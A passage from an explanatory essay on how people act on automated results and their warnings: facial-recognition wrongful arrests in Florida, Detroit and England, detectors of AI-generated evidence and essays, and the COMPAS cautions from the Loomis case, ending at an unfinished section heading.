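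An officer who went to the restaurant the next morning took two photographs with his phone. The ACLU believes they show a computer screen playing the security footage, so glare and lost detail made a poor image worse. The man's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. Scott O'Connell, the investigating officer, had the footage itself but allegedly sent these photographs to neighbouring agencies and asked whether anyone knew the man.

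James Walters, a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, ran a search. According to O'Connell's notes, Walters emailed him on 15 December to report "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. The lawyers believe that Walters did not warn in the email that the result was only a lead, or mention the quality of the picture, the number of other candidates or their scores. If so, O'Connell received only one name, although Walters may have seen a list of similar faces.

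O'Connell telephoned Dillon the same day. Dillon told him that he had never visited Jacksonville Beach and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. In January another officer showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager, who picked Dillon and wrote that she was "100% percent sure". She had been working that night but had not seen everything that happened. She had also told O'Connell that the man was a regular customer, which seems unlikely for someone who lives 300 miles away. A search of licence-plate readers found neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county around that date. This also suggested that he was not there, though it is weak evidence by itself, since a driver can miss the readers or use another car.

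O'Connell applied for a warrant in July 2024, and a judge signed it on 1 August. The application repeated the 93 per cent figure and described the man the manager had picked as "the same subject identified by Sergeant Walters using facial recognition technology". According to the complaint, it left out:

- the poor quality of the picture
- the police department's own rule that results are "strictly investigative leads"
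- Dillon's denial and his scar
- the distance to his home, and the manager's remark about a regular customer
- the licence-plate search

The judge therefore had a precise number and an apparently separate witness, and no obvious reason to doubt either.

The police say the match was not the only ground for the arrest. Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* reports that two witnesses picked Dillon, whereas the complaint describes only the manager doing so. Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, said of any officer who offered a face match as grounds for arrest, "I would probably kick you out of my office".

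Everyone involved seems to have expected someone else to check the match. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) announced the suit in June. The Pinellas sheriff's office, then a defendant, responded that results are "never 'matches'" and blamed the Jacksonville Beach officer. The Jacksonville Beach police said it was up to the State Attorney whether to go ahead with a warrant. The amended complaint, filed in July, no longer names the Pinellas office. In it, the plaintiff asks the court to order written policies and training, and lists safeguards the Jacksonville sheriff's office allegedly lacked, including a minimum image quality, disclosure of all candidates and their scores, and a ban on terms like "93% match".

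The lawyers describe a second arrest. In March 2026 the sheriff's office arrested Jalil Richardson over a car theft, after calling a search result an "85% match" and showing the victim a photo lineup. Richardson had been at work in North Carolina, 400 miles away. He spent nearly three months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges.

### Why a photo lineup adds little

Both investigations used a lineup to confirm the match. A lineup normally adds evidence because a witness has little reason to pick an innocent suspect over the other people shown. Suppose a witness picks the culprit 70 per cent of the time, and picks an innocent suspect found by ordinary police work 7 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio for a pick is then 0.7 / 0.07 = 10.

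Face recognition finds suspects by their resemblance to the culprit. The police then choose the other photographs for their resemblance to the suspect, so an innocent suspect will often look more like the culprit than anyone else in the lineup. If witnesses pick such a lookalike 50 per cent of the time, the ratio falls to 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4. In the Florida row of the table, the chance that the suspect is the culprit starts at 2.3 per cent. A ratio of 10 would raise it to 19 per cent, but a ratio of 1.4 would raise it only to about 3 per cent.

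These rates are invented, but the problem is common. The ACLU counts fifteen publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed false matches, and in more than half of them a witness had picked the wrong person from a lineup. "Of course they're going to pick him," Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitnesses, told The Washington Post.

### Warnings that stopped on the way

The man in the hood and mask had beaten a security guard at a train station near St. Louis. Under the city's policy, search results were "nonscientific" and should not be the sole basis for any decision. Detectives nonetheless put one of the men named in the results, Christopher Gatlin, in a lineup and showed it to the guard, although a brain injury from the attack had left him with almost no memory of it. The guard first leaned towards another man, and picked Gatlin after a detective prompted him.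 The police complaint said only that Gatlin "has been identified". It did not mention that a computer search had started the case or that the picture was bad. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail. A judge threw out the identification in February 2024 after watching a recording of the lineup, and prosecutors dropped the case the next month.

In Detroit, a trained examiner reviewed the software's results before detectives received a lead. Jennifer Coulson, who worked for the state of Michigan, searched for a man filmed stealing watches. The program returned hundreds of photographs, and she wrongly chose Robert Williams. In 2023 she testified that features such as his facial hair and the thickness of his lips had persuaded her. The state police told The Washington Post that they rely on investigators to corroborate every lead, but Detroit's detectives followed up hers with another lineup. They arrested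 Williams in January 2020 and held him for about thirty hours.

Human review also failed in England. On 8 January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer, at his home in Southampton for a burglary 100 miles away in Milton Keynes, a city he had never visited. Wilding and Booth describe the case in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*. Thames Valley Police had matched security footage to a custody photograph from 2021, which was on file because of an earlier wrongful arrest. Choudhury, who is 26 and has a beard, thought the burglar looked about 18 and was clean-shaven. Officers held him for nearly ten hours. By his account, those who finally came to interview him said they could tell from the pictures that he was the wrong man.

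Under British guidance, a match is only an investigative lead, and a trained operator and then an investigating officer are supposed to compare the faces. English police can arrest on reasonable suspicion without a warrant, so that comparison was apparently the last check before Choudhury's arrest. Thames Valley Police conceded to him that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology", but they deny that it was unlawful, on the grounds that officers had made their own visual assessment. If Choudhury's description of the footage is right, that defence is weak, since comparing the two pictures carefully should have cleared him. He is claiming damages for false imprisonment and for breaches of data protection, privacy and equality law, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software*.

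South Wales Police paid damages to another man after a similar mistake. Wilding reports that the man was 32nd on the candidate list. A detective who knew that 31 people had ranked above him would surely have hesitated, so a report on a match should at least include the candidate's rank.

Better checks on the picture would not have prevented every wrongful arrest. Miami police arrested Jason Vernau over a fraudulent $36,000 cheque after face recognition correctly identified him in a bank's security footage. The bank had sent the wrong clip, which showed him cashing a legitimate $1,500 cheque. Only ordinary detective work, such as checking the time of the transaction, could have caught the bank's mistake.

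### How departments follow their own rules

The Washington Post identified 75 American police departments that use face recognition. Forty shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests, and 23 of those gave enough detail to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Fifteen of the 23 had arrested people without independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

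The 23 departments may not be typical of all 75. If none of the other 52 ever did this, the overall share would be 20 per cent, and if all of them did, it would be 89 per cent. Even at 20 per cent, a written rule often fails to stop officers from relying on a match.

The wording of the rules is partly to blame. Jacksonville Beach tells officers to act on the agency's own identification and "not solely" on the search results. An officer could reasonably think that a lineup satisfies this, and the policy doesn't explain what else would. Such a rule also applies equally to every match, so it gives a detective no way to tell a sharp passport-style photograph from a phone picture of a screen, as a flag on the particular result would.

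Defence lawyers cannot make up for this if they never hear of the search. The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) found that hundreds of Americans had been arrested after a match, many of whom never knew about the match. In January 2025 only seven states had laws explicitly requiring disclosure.

### New limits in the United States

Detroit settled with Williams in June 2024, paying $300,000 and agreeing that officers must collect independent evidence against a person found by face recognition before they seek an arrest warrant. According to the ACLU, Detroit and Indiana now specifically forbid arrests based only on a match followed by a lineup, which closes the gap in rules like Jacksonville Beach's. Maine, Maryland, Massachusetts and Montana restrict police use by law, and at least twenty jurisdictions, including San Francisco,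 Boston and Vermont, have banned it.

A federal court has since let a constitutional challenge proceed against an arrest allegedly based on a face match alone. Alain Vizcay Osorio sued a detective in Florence, Kentucky, who arrested him for cheque fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. The Post's investigation found four arrests by Florence police without independent corroboration. In November 2026, as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports, Judge Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit. He held that police may not arrest someone on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and that the detective had no immunity at this stage. The ruling helps people arrested on a match alone, but a case like Dillon's would raise the harder question of whether a lineup built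 around the match counts as corroboration.

### The British dispute over the threshold

In September 2024 British police chiefs learned of a National Physical Laboratory review, which had found that the national database's program was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold for suggesting a match, which gave police fewer doubtful names and greatly reduced the bias. The council reversed the change the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. Wilding and Boffey obtained council documents showing that the higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a possible match from 56 to 14 per cent.

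At the current rate of about 25,000 searches a month, the higher threshold would reduce the number that return a candidate from 14,000 to 3,500, so the forces' objection was serious. But the two percentages include both correct and incorrect candidates, so they don't show how many real suspects the higher threshold would have missed.

The laboratory's later results, which the Home Office (Britain's interior ministry) published in December 2025, show how the risk of a false positive varies by ethnicity and age. They give the false positive rate at certain settings, which here means the share of searches that return a candidate even though the person in the probe image is not in the database. The ethnicity figures below are cited by Wilding and Booth, and the age figures come from *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*, by Choudhury's solicitor, Gould.

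| Group | False positives |
|---|---|
| Black | 5.5% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| White | 0.04% |
| Aged 21 to 29 | 5.2% |
| Aged 41 to 76 | 0.1% |

At these rates, searches for people who are not in the database would produce a false lead 4 times in 10,000 for white people and 400 times in 10,000 for Asian people. A single error rate for everyone would hide this difference, just as a single accuracy figure hides a tool's failures on blurred photographs. A detective who receives a match for a young Asian man would need the error rate for young Asian men.

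The forces argued that the bias carried little risk because people make the final decision. Choudhury's arrest is evidence against that, although nobody can tell from a single case whether the higher threshold would have prevented it. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC) said that forces had used the technology "without adequate safeguards" and that the lack of known harm at the time was "more by luck than design". The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to say which threshold is now in use, so outsiders cannot tell which of the laboratory's error rates applies to a particular search.

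Police could have kept the leads from the lower threshold and still disclosed the doubt about them by flagging every candidate who scored below the higher one. The Home Office instead relied on general reminders. According to its account of the tests, *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55*, police reissued their training and guidance, and ministers asked the inspectorate to look into the matter. The inspectors still found investigators who "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence", according to Bot Mutiny (RFR stands for retrospective facial recognition, a search made after the event). In a small number of cases, officers had relied too heavily on the results and taken inappropriate action. A week earlier, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) had announced new legislation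 and an independent watchdog.

### The police case for face recognition

Face recognition can find suspects whom police might never have thought of. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* describes a man who admitted to burgling 79 properties after a search identified him. In another case, several men forced their way into a vulnerable woman's home and one assaulted her. Police had a name within ten minutes and made an arrest within a day. American investigators used the technology after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, and also gathered phone location data and social media posts. In the burglary and Capitol cases, a confession or other evidence supported the match, as should happen with any investigative lead.

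The software has also improved since 2019, when federal tests found that some programs misidentified Asian and Black people up to 100 times as often as white men. The Washington Post describes its performance in laboratory tests with clear photographs as nearly perfect. But Katie Kinsey of the Policing Project at New York University told the newspaper that nobody had independently tested its accuracy as police typically use it, with poor surveillance images and an officer choosing from a list.

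Britain plans to replace its current program with one from the French company Idemia. In tests, the new program found the right person every time and returned no false candidates in any demographic group, at thresholds between 3052 and 3981 on its own scale, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. That is far better than the current program's record, but a test with no errors does not prove that the error rate is zero. If a group's result came from 500 searches, for example, the true rate could be as high as 0.6 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. That would mean up to 60 false leads in 10,000 searches for people who are not in the database.

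The threshold matters for the new program too, because forces that want more leads could set it below the tested range. Police can also use good software badly. Florida's FACES system also runs on Idemia's algorithms, according to Biometric Update, though perhaps in a different version. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office uses FACES for its searches. If Walters used FACES in Dillon's case, a better program might have ranked the faces differently, but the judge who signed the warrant would still have needed to know how poor the picture was.

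## Detectors of AI-made images, video and text that decline to answer

A Canadian team is building a free tool to help courts spot fabricated evidence. Maura Grossman, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo who also teaches law, directs the project with Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto. Several detection algorithms examine an item and vote on whether AI made it. By October 2026, Grossman had tried the tool in two real-life situations, and both times the algorithms' votes were too divided to be helpful, according to The Canadian Press' *Building tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence is 'challenging'* (2026).

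Two trials are far too few to estimate how often this will happen. The project is also only halfway through its two years, and the University of Ottawa puts its budget at $700,000. Wilbur (2026) explains in *An AI safety solution network is designing a framework* that the researchers train their models on real documents and images paired with closely matched fakes. They want the tool to give a confidence score and its reasons, such as odd shadows or a suspicious time stamp, and they plan contests in which outsiders try to get forgeries past it. Grossman doesn't expect to stop the most sophisticated criminals. She has in mind a family-court judge who hears a recording of a parent screaming at the children when nobody in the case can afford an expert.

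### How a vote produces no answer

Imagine a simple version with five detectors, which gives a verdict only if at least four agree. If each detector is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, then:

P(correct verdict) = 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

P(wrong verdict) = 5(1 − p)⁴p + (1 − p)⁵

In all other cases the vote is 3–2 and the tool gives no verdict.

| Each detector is right | Correct verdict | Wrong verdict | No verdict | Share of verdicts that are wrong |
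|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 73.7% | 0.7% | 25.6% | 0.9% |
| 60% of the time | 33.7% | 8.7% | 57.6% | 20.5% |
| 50% of the time | 18.75% | 18.75% | 62.5% | 50% |

This is a form of selective prediction that uses disagreement among the detectors to measure risk. On material the detectors handle well, voting cuts the error rate from 20 per cent to under 1 per cent and leaves a quarter of the items undecided. The tool declines more often on harder material, without anyone having to define what makes an item hard, but still not nearly often enough. Five detectors that do no better than chance would give a verdict on 37.5 per cent of items, and half of those verdicts would be wrong.

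The table also assumes that the detectors make their mistakes independently. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 recordings share some feature that fools all five detectors, and that each detector is right 80 per cent of the time on the other 900. Those 900 produce about 664 correct verdicts and 6 wrong ones. Adding the 100 gives 106 wrong verdicts out of 770, or 14 per cent instead of 0.9. The detectors are also unanimous on all 100, so a judge would see complete agreement on recordings where the tool had failed. DNA analysts at the same laboratory tend to repeat each other's miscounts for a similar reason.

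Detectors are likely to share weaknesses because developers often train them on the same collections. *VendorBench-100* (2026), a comparison of detectors for fake images, warns that traces of JPEG compression can produce high test scores that have little to do with spotting fakes. If most of the real photographs in a collection are JPEG files and most of the fakes are not, a detector can score well just by recognising JPEGs. Five detectors trained on that collection might all label a fake as real if it was saved as a JPEG. The Canadian team could measure this risk by counting how often pairs of its algorithms misjudge the same items, using items already known to be real or fake.

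### Files that have been copied and compressed

Grossman blames part of the difficulty on what happens to a file before it reaches court. Social media sites compress pictures and usually strip out their metadata, the attached record of details such as the time and device. People then email the pictures, which changes the data again. By the time of a lawsuit three years later, the original is probably gone.

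Compression discards fine detail that viewers hardly notice but that a detector may rely on. *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (2026) tested video detectors at two standard compression settings. A detector designed to pick up traces in the image's frequencies scored about 0.82 on lightly compressed videos and 0.64 on heavily compressed ones. A simpler version of the same detector scored about the same at both settings. The researchers had trained both detectors on videos at several levels of compression, so this training was not enough to prevent the drop.

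A fixed limit on compression would miss some damaged files. If a video is heavily compressed and then saved again at high quality, the new file may meet the limit even though the detail is gone. A strict limit would also exclude much of what people bring to family courts, which is often a copy of a copy.

Missing metadata is weak evidence of forgery, since genuine pictures can lose theirs too. According to guidance from the Canadian Judicial Council, intact logs and metadata can help show that nobody changed a file after it was saved, but not that its content was real to begin with (summarised in Lee, 2026, *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*).

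Watermarks avoid some of these problems. Since 2023 Google has hidden a mark called SynthID in the images its AI tools make, and the mark survives cropping and ordinary editing. In October 2026 the company opened a website where anyone can check a picture or video for the mark. Novak (2026) reports in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes* that the site recognises only material made with tools from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, so a picture without the mark could still come from any other company's generator. Novak had made an entirely fake picture of Donald Trump and the Texas politician Ken Paxton on a golf course with Grimace, a McDonald's mascot. Google's Gemini chatbot told him that Grimace had been added to a real photograph of the two men. Grossman adds that people can remove watermarks from fakes or put them on genuine files.

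### Detectors tested on newer fakes

Detectors do much worse on fakes that differ from those they were trained on. *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (2026) used more than 50,000 video clips to build a test set of deepfakes that had spread online. Detectors that scored up to 99.6 per cent on FF++, an older laboratory collection of altered face videos, scored much lower on the new set. The study also examined how detection is affected by lighting, head position, movement and objects covering part of the face, which people filming on phones often can't control the way a laboratory can.

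*DF26* (2026) tested leading detectors on videos from recent generators. It measured AUROC, the percentage chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake above a randomly chosen real video. A perfect detector scores 100, and guessing scores 50. The best detector averaged 72.7. One detector scored 92.9 on videos from Wan 2.2 but did no better than chance on videos from HunyuanVideo 1.5. Someone given an anonymous clip doesn't know which generator made it, if any, so they can't tell which figure applies.

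The researchers blame much of the failure on old training data, and developers can collect new data. But when the researchers retrained the best-scoring model on newer videos, the result depended heavily on which generator had made them. Training on Wan 2.2 left the average score almost unchanged, while training on a third generator, LTX 2.3, lowered it. Updating a detector may therefore help it detect one new kind of fake but not others.

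Commercial products have similar trouble. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes an earlier test in which no commercial system reached 90 per cent accuracy on deepfakes that people shared on social media in 2024. It also cites a benchmark on which changing only the quality of a picture defeated most open-source detectors.

*Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) collected 200 authentic images of legal evidence and had six AI models make 1,200 synthetic counterparts. It then tested whether people and four AI models that can interpret images could tell the real images from the synthetic ones, and concluded that neither group was reliable enough for legal use. Pooled accuracy would be especially misleading on a collection like this, because a program that called every picture fake would be right 86 per cent of the time.

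OpenAI also warned in October 2026 that courts may have no reliable way to spot deepfake evidence (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake*, 2026). American judges were then considering changes to the evidence rules, including a draft Rule 901(c) on suspected fakes. Meta joined OpenAI in saying that deepfakes could make things harder for US courts. Both companies build generators and would benefit if they could say that fakes are easy to catch, so the warning deserves some weight. Only 15 of 931 judges in a survey had faced a challenge to evidence as a deepfake, so courts have had little chance to find out how detectors perform in real disputes.

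### AI-writing detectors in universities

University misconduct panels have far more experience with detectors, because many universities already run students' essays through one. OpenAI released a detector for AI-written text in January 2023. It correctly identified only 26 per cent of such text in the company's tests (OpenAI, *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text*, 2023), and the company withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy.

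Turnitin, whose software many universities already used to find plagiarism, launched a detector in the same year. It reports the percentage of an essay that it classifies as AI-written. Like a 93 per cent face match, this figure is easy to misread as a probability, in this case that the student cheated.

Turnitin's AI-writing detector gives no figure for documents with fewer than 300 words of continuous prose. The minimum was 150 words at launch, but the company raised it after finding that the detector was more accurate on longer texts. If the result falls between 1 and 19 per cent, the report shows an asterisk instead of the number and highlights no sentences. Turnitin says false positives are more common in that range. The company puts the false-positive rate below 1 per cent for documents in which the detector finds at least 20 per cent AI writing. In 2023 its chief product officer estimated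 that the detector missed about 15 per cent of AI writing, which she described as a trade-off for keeping false accusations low.

A detector that catches 85 per cent of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1 per cent of human-written ones can still produce many false accusations. If 1,000 of 10,000 essays are AI-written, it correctly flags 850 and wrongly flags 90, so about one in ten flagged students is innocent. If only 200 are AI-written, it correctly flags 170 and wrongly flags 98, so more than a third of the flagged students are innocent.

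The asterisk hides the number but still shows that the software found something, because a result of zero appears as zero. A suspicious instructor might treat that as a reason to look harder at the student, which would defeat the purpose of hiding an unreliable number. Using the asterisk for zero as well would remove this signal, but honest students would lose the benefit of a clean result.

More seriously, neither rule covers most of the ways in which an essay can be unusual. The length limit does check the input, but hiding low scores only filters the output, and does nothing for a student whose own writing scores 60 per cent. paNOW reports Grossman as saying that commercial detectors often produce false positives and are biased against non-native English speakers. If a detector has that bias, those students need a warning on their high scores, which the software reports in full.

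A panel can come to treat a detector's score as proof, as happened at Australian Catholic University. ABC News, Australia's public broadcaster, reported in October 2025 that the university had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90 per cent of them related to AI. The university called the figures substantially overstated. One accused student, in her final year of nursing, waited six months to be cleared, and her transcript was marked "results withheld" while she applied for graduate jobs. Students described having to hand over notes and internet search histories to show that they had written their own work, so in practice they had to prove their innocence.

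The university said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, including every case in which Turnitin's report was the only evidence. It stopped using the detector in March 2025. Turnitin tells institutions not to punish a student based on its score alone. Like the rule that a face match is only a lead, that advice did not prevent the score from triggering investigations that were themselves a punishment.

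Abandoning detectors altogether may be an overreaction, because some are now very good. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested four detectors, not including Turnitin's, on a large collection of human and AI-written text. One, Pangram, had false-positive and false-negative rates near zero. It mostly performed as well on passages of under 50 words and on text run through "humanizer" programs, which are meant to disguise AI writing. Turnitin's 300-word minimum is therefore a limit of its product rather than of detection in general.

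Jabarian and Imas also suggest a better way to set the rules, in which an institution first decides what share of innocent writers it is prepared to accuse and then compares how much AI text each detector finds within that cap. Pangram was the only one of the four to meet a cap of 0.5 per cent and still detect AI text accurately. That cap would still allow up to 45 false accusations among the 9,000 honest essays in the example. The study dates from August 2025, so a university would want to repeat the test on its own students' work and on newer models.

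### Whether a tool that often declines is useful

A detector that reaches no verdict in either of its real trials sounds like a failure. Courts most need help with disputed items, which are likely to be harder than the average test item because people can spot obvious fakes without software. If the tool handles clean files well but declines to answer on everything people dispute, it gives a judge almost no help. It could even harm self-represented litigants who put time and hope into a check that was never likely to work.

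The usual way to get more answers from a group of detectors is to accept weaker agreement among them. With five detectors that are each right 60 per cent of the time, a simple majority would always give a verdict, but 32 per cent of verdicts would be wrong. Requiring four votes lowers that to 20.5 per cent of verdicts, which is still far too high for a court. British police faced a similar choice with face recognition and went back to the lower threshold because they wanted more leads. When the tool declines to answer, a family-court judge can still rely on witnesses and documents, whereas a confident wrong verdict may discourage everyone from looking at them.

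On balance, a tool that declines to answer is better for courts, provided its developers publish how often it declines on compressed, copied files like those in real cases. The tool should also record every run. Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Deepfakes in Courtrooms* warns that some detection tools give different results when run repeatedly on the same item. A party could therefore rerun a tool until it gave a useful result, and show the court only that one.

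### What to make of an inconclusive result

The evidential value of an inconclusive result is itself a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(inconclusive | item is fake) / P(inconclusive | item is real)

If the tool is inconclusive on 58 per cent of both fakes and real items, as in the voting example, the ratio is 1 and the result should not change the judge's opinion. If it were instead inconclusive on 60 per cent of fakes and 30 per cent of real items, the ratio would be 2, and an inconclusive result would raise a 10 per cent suspicion of forgery to about 18 per cent. But a judge could use that ratio only if somebody had measured it on similar material, and for most detectors nobody has. Without such a measurement, the sensible course is to disregard the result.

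Both sides will be tempted to overstate an inconclusive result. The party offering a video may say that even specialised software found nothing wrong with it, and the opponent may say that the software cast doubt on it. Some defence lawyers already exploit the existence of good fakes to discredit genuine evidence, a tactic that the National Center for State Courts' *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts* calls "the deepfake defense". An inconclusive result could make that argument seem to have scientific support when it doesn't.

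The Canadian Judicial Council's guidance deals with this by directing judges to the rest of the evidence. According to Lee's summary, a claim that a recording is fake needs its own support, such as unexplained edits, a missing original, a gap in the file's history or a motive to fabricate it. In *R. v. Medow*, an Ontario court accepted that deepfake technology exists and is improving, but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage. The guidance regards commercial detectors as useful for screening but not reliable enough to settle whether something is real. A party that relies on one should have an expert explain its method and error rates. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof before the International Criminal Court* (Dashti, 2026) likewise treats detector results as context that cannot be decisive, and insists that doubts about a recording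 must not shift the burden of proof away from the prosecution.

A university that accuses a student also bears the burden of proof, so if the software reports that an essay was too short to assess, or shows an asterisk, the panel has nothing from the detector to put to the student. The panel can still ask the student to talk about the essay or show earlier drafts if it had another reason for suspicion. A student who kept no drafts should not be worse off because the software declined to answer.

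## Whether judges, jurors and examiners use the warnings they receive

Judges sometimes receive a warning along with a result and must decide how far to trust the result. Wisconsin has required written warnings about a program called COMPAS since its Supreme Court decided Eric Loomis's case in 2016.

Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting in La Crosse. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing from a traffic officer and to driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. A corrections officer then prepared a report for the sentencing judge and attached scores from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime. COMPAS uses the person's criminal record and an interview to give three scores from 1 to 10, and all three put Loomis at high risk.

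The report already warned that the scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone went to prison. Judge Scott Horne nevertheless told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community, and listed "the risk assessment tools" among his reasons for refusing probation. He imposed six years in prison and five of supervision. When Loomis challenged the sentence, Horne said it would have been exactly the same without the score.

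### The five cautions

In the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the justices upheld the sentence. They ruled that judges may consider COMPAS scores but may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Judges must also give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Any report with a COMPAS score must list these limits and add five cautions:

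- The company that makes COMPAS treats its method as a trade secret and does not disclose how it weighs the factors.
- The scores rest on group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk person.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the scores rate too many minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a study to check it on Wisconsin's population. Tools like this need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
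- The developers meant COMPAS for the corrections department's decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The fourth caution concerns the validated range. Other states had measured COMPAS's accuracy, but Wisconsin had not, so the caution applied equally to every defendant in the state and could not help a judge tell which defendants COMPAS assessed accurately.

A more specific warning was possible. According to the corrections department's own guidance, a young, unemployed offender who was first arrested at an early age and has a record of failing on supervision will score medium or high for violence, even if they have never committed a violent offence. Flagging that defendant's violence score would give the judge a warning specific enough to act on.

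The justices thought general cautions were enough for several reasons. Without a score, judges would often have to rely on intuition, and the court preferred them to have more information. It expected judges to disregard a score that conflicted with the other evidence, much as the corrections department expects its staff to disagree with the score in about 10 per cent of cases. Loomis could also check the 21 questions and answers in his COMPAS report, though not the formula. The court also concluded that Horne had given the score little or no weight. That conclusion relies heavily on his own account, and people are not always aware of what has influenced them.

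Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wanted judges to explain on the record COMPAS's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to each defendant. This would at least have required them to address the warning. She wrote that "the court needed all the help it could get," noting that lawyers for both sides had struggled to explain how the tool works and that her colleagues had refused a brief from its maker.

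### Why a general caution gives a judge so little

*State v. Loomis* (2017), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, predicted that the cautions would not work, mainly because they give judges no guidance on how much to discount a score. The caution about minority offenders mentions only "questions". One of the studies behind it found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants as future criminals nearly twice as often as white defendants. The caution includes neither this figure nor the fact that the company disputes the analysis.

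Even a judge who applied a general caution perfectly would gain little from it. Suppose that 40 per cent of defendants reoffend, and that the program normally gives a high score to 60 per cent of those who will reoffend and 20 per cent of those who will not, a likelihood ratio of 3. Suppose also that the program is useless for one defendant in ten, giving high scores to 40 per cent of both groups.

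| What the judge knows | Estimated chance that a high scorer will reoffend |
|---|---|
| No warning | 67% |
| One score in ten is worthless, but not which | 64% |
| A correct flag on each worthless score | 40% if flagged, 67% if not |

The general caution lowers the estimate by three percentage points for everyone. A flag lowers it by 27 points for the few defendants it concerns and does not change it for the others. The Wisconsin cautions are less informative than the middle row because they do not state how often the score is worthless.

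### An experiment with the Wisconsin cautions

*Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested the warnings on 878 Americans who had jury experience but were not judges. For each of fifty real cases, participants estimated how likely the defendant was to reoffend within two years and decided whether to grant bail. The researchers knew whether each defendant had in fact reoffended in that time.

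The cautions changed the participants' risk estimates and their confidence, but not their bail decisions. For example, someone who refuses bail whenever the risk seems higher than 50 per cent would still refuse it if a warning lowered their estimate from 70 to 62 per cent. The participants also did not get better at identifying the defendants who reoffended.

Engel and Grgić-Hlača then tried to make the warnings more effective. They put the warnings into plain language and told participants how inaccurate the predictions were, but the results were essentially the same. They also showed participants the prediction before they made their own decision, because people might be reluctant to revise a decision they had already made. That made no difference. Giving participants feedback and paying them for being right had a small and only weakly significant effect.

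Strong graphical warnings, combined with the feedback and payment, finally made people less likely to follow the program. But they rejected its advice more often when that advice was closer to the truth. A warning can therefore lead to worse decisions if it makes people more suspicious without helping them tell which advice to reject.

The experiment is good evidence against relying on general cautions, but it does not show how Wisconsin's judges respond. Because they see many such reports, they might learn from experience which scores to doubt, or they might equally stop reading a warning paragraph that is the same in every report.

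### Mock jurors who hear an error rate

An error rate gives jurors something more definite than a caution. Garrett, Crozier and Grady (2020), in *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence*, recruited 897 people online to act as jurors. Each read about a convenience-store robbery with a single piece of evidence linking the defendant to the crime. The researchers varied three things at random:

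- whether the evidence was a fingerprint or a voice comparison
- whether the expert declared a match or gave a likelihood ratio
- whether the judge's instructions were generic or included an error rate

Hearing an error rate multiplied the odds of a guilty vote by 0.32 when the evidence was a fingerprint. If 60 per cent of jurors would otherwise have convicted, about 32 per cent would do so after hearing the error rate. Hearing one did not produce a similar drop for voice comparison, which jurors already distrusted. The odds of a guilty vote were about seven times as high with fingerprints as with voices.

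Garrett and colleagues conclude that jurors adjust the weight of forensic evidence according to how reliable they already thought it was. An error rate may therefore matter most for a tool with a strong reputation. It could correct jurors who assume that face recognition is nearly infallible, but those who already distrust the technology might hardly react.

How the expert expressed the conclusion also mattered. Garrett and colleagues reported that the error rate did not reduce guilty votes when the fingerprint expert gave a likelihood ratio. Jurors may have found it hard to combine the two numbers, or the likelihood ratio may already have conveyed that the match was uncertain.

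Fewer guilty votes do not necessarily mean that jurors used the error rate correctly. Suppose a method declares a match for every true source and for one innocent person in 50, so a match has a likelihood ratio of 50. If the other evidence puts the probability that the defendant left the print at 10 per cent, the match raises it to about 85 per cent. One juror could reasonably acquit at 85 per cent and still regard the print as strong evidence, while another could acquit because they thought any error rate made the print worthless.

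An error rate is a useful warning about ordinary mistakes, but jurors cannot tell from it whether an input falls outside the range covered by the validation study. When an input does, quoting the study's error rate could even make jurors trust the evidence more than they should.

### How people read a likelihood ratio

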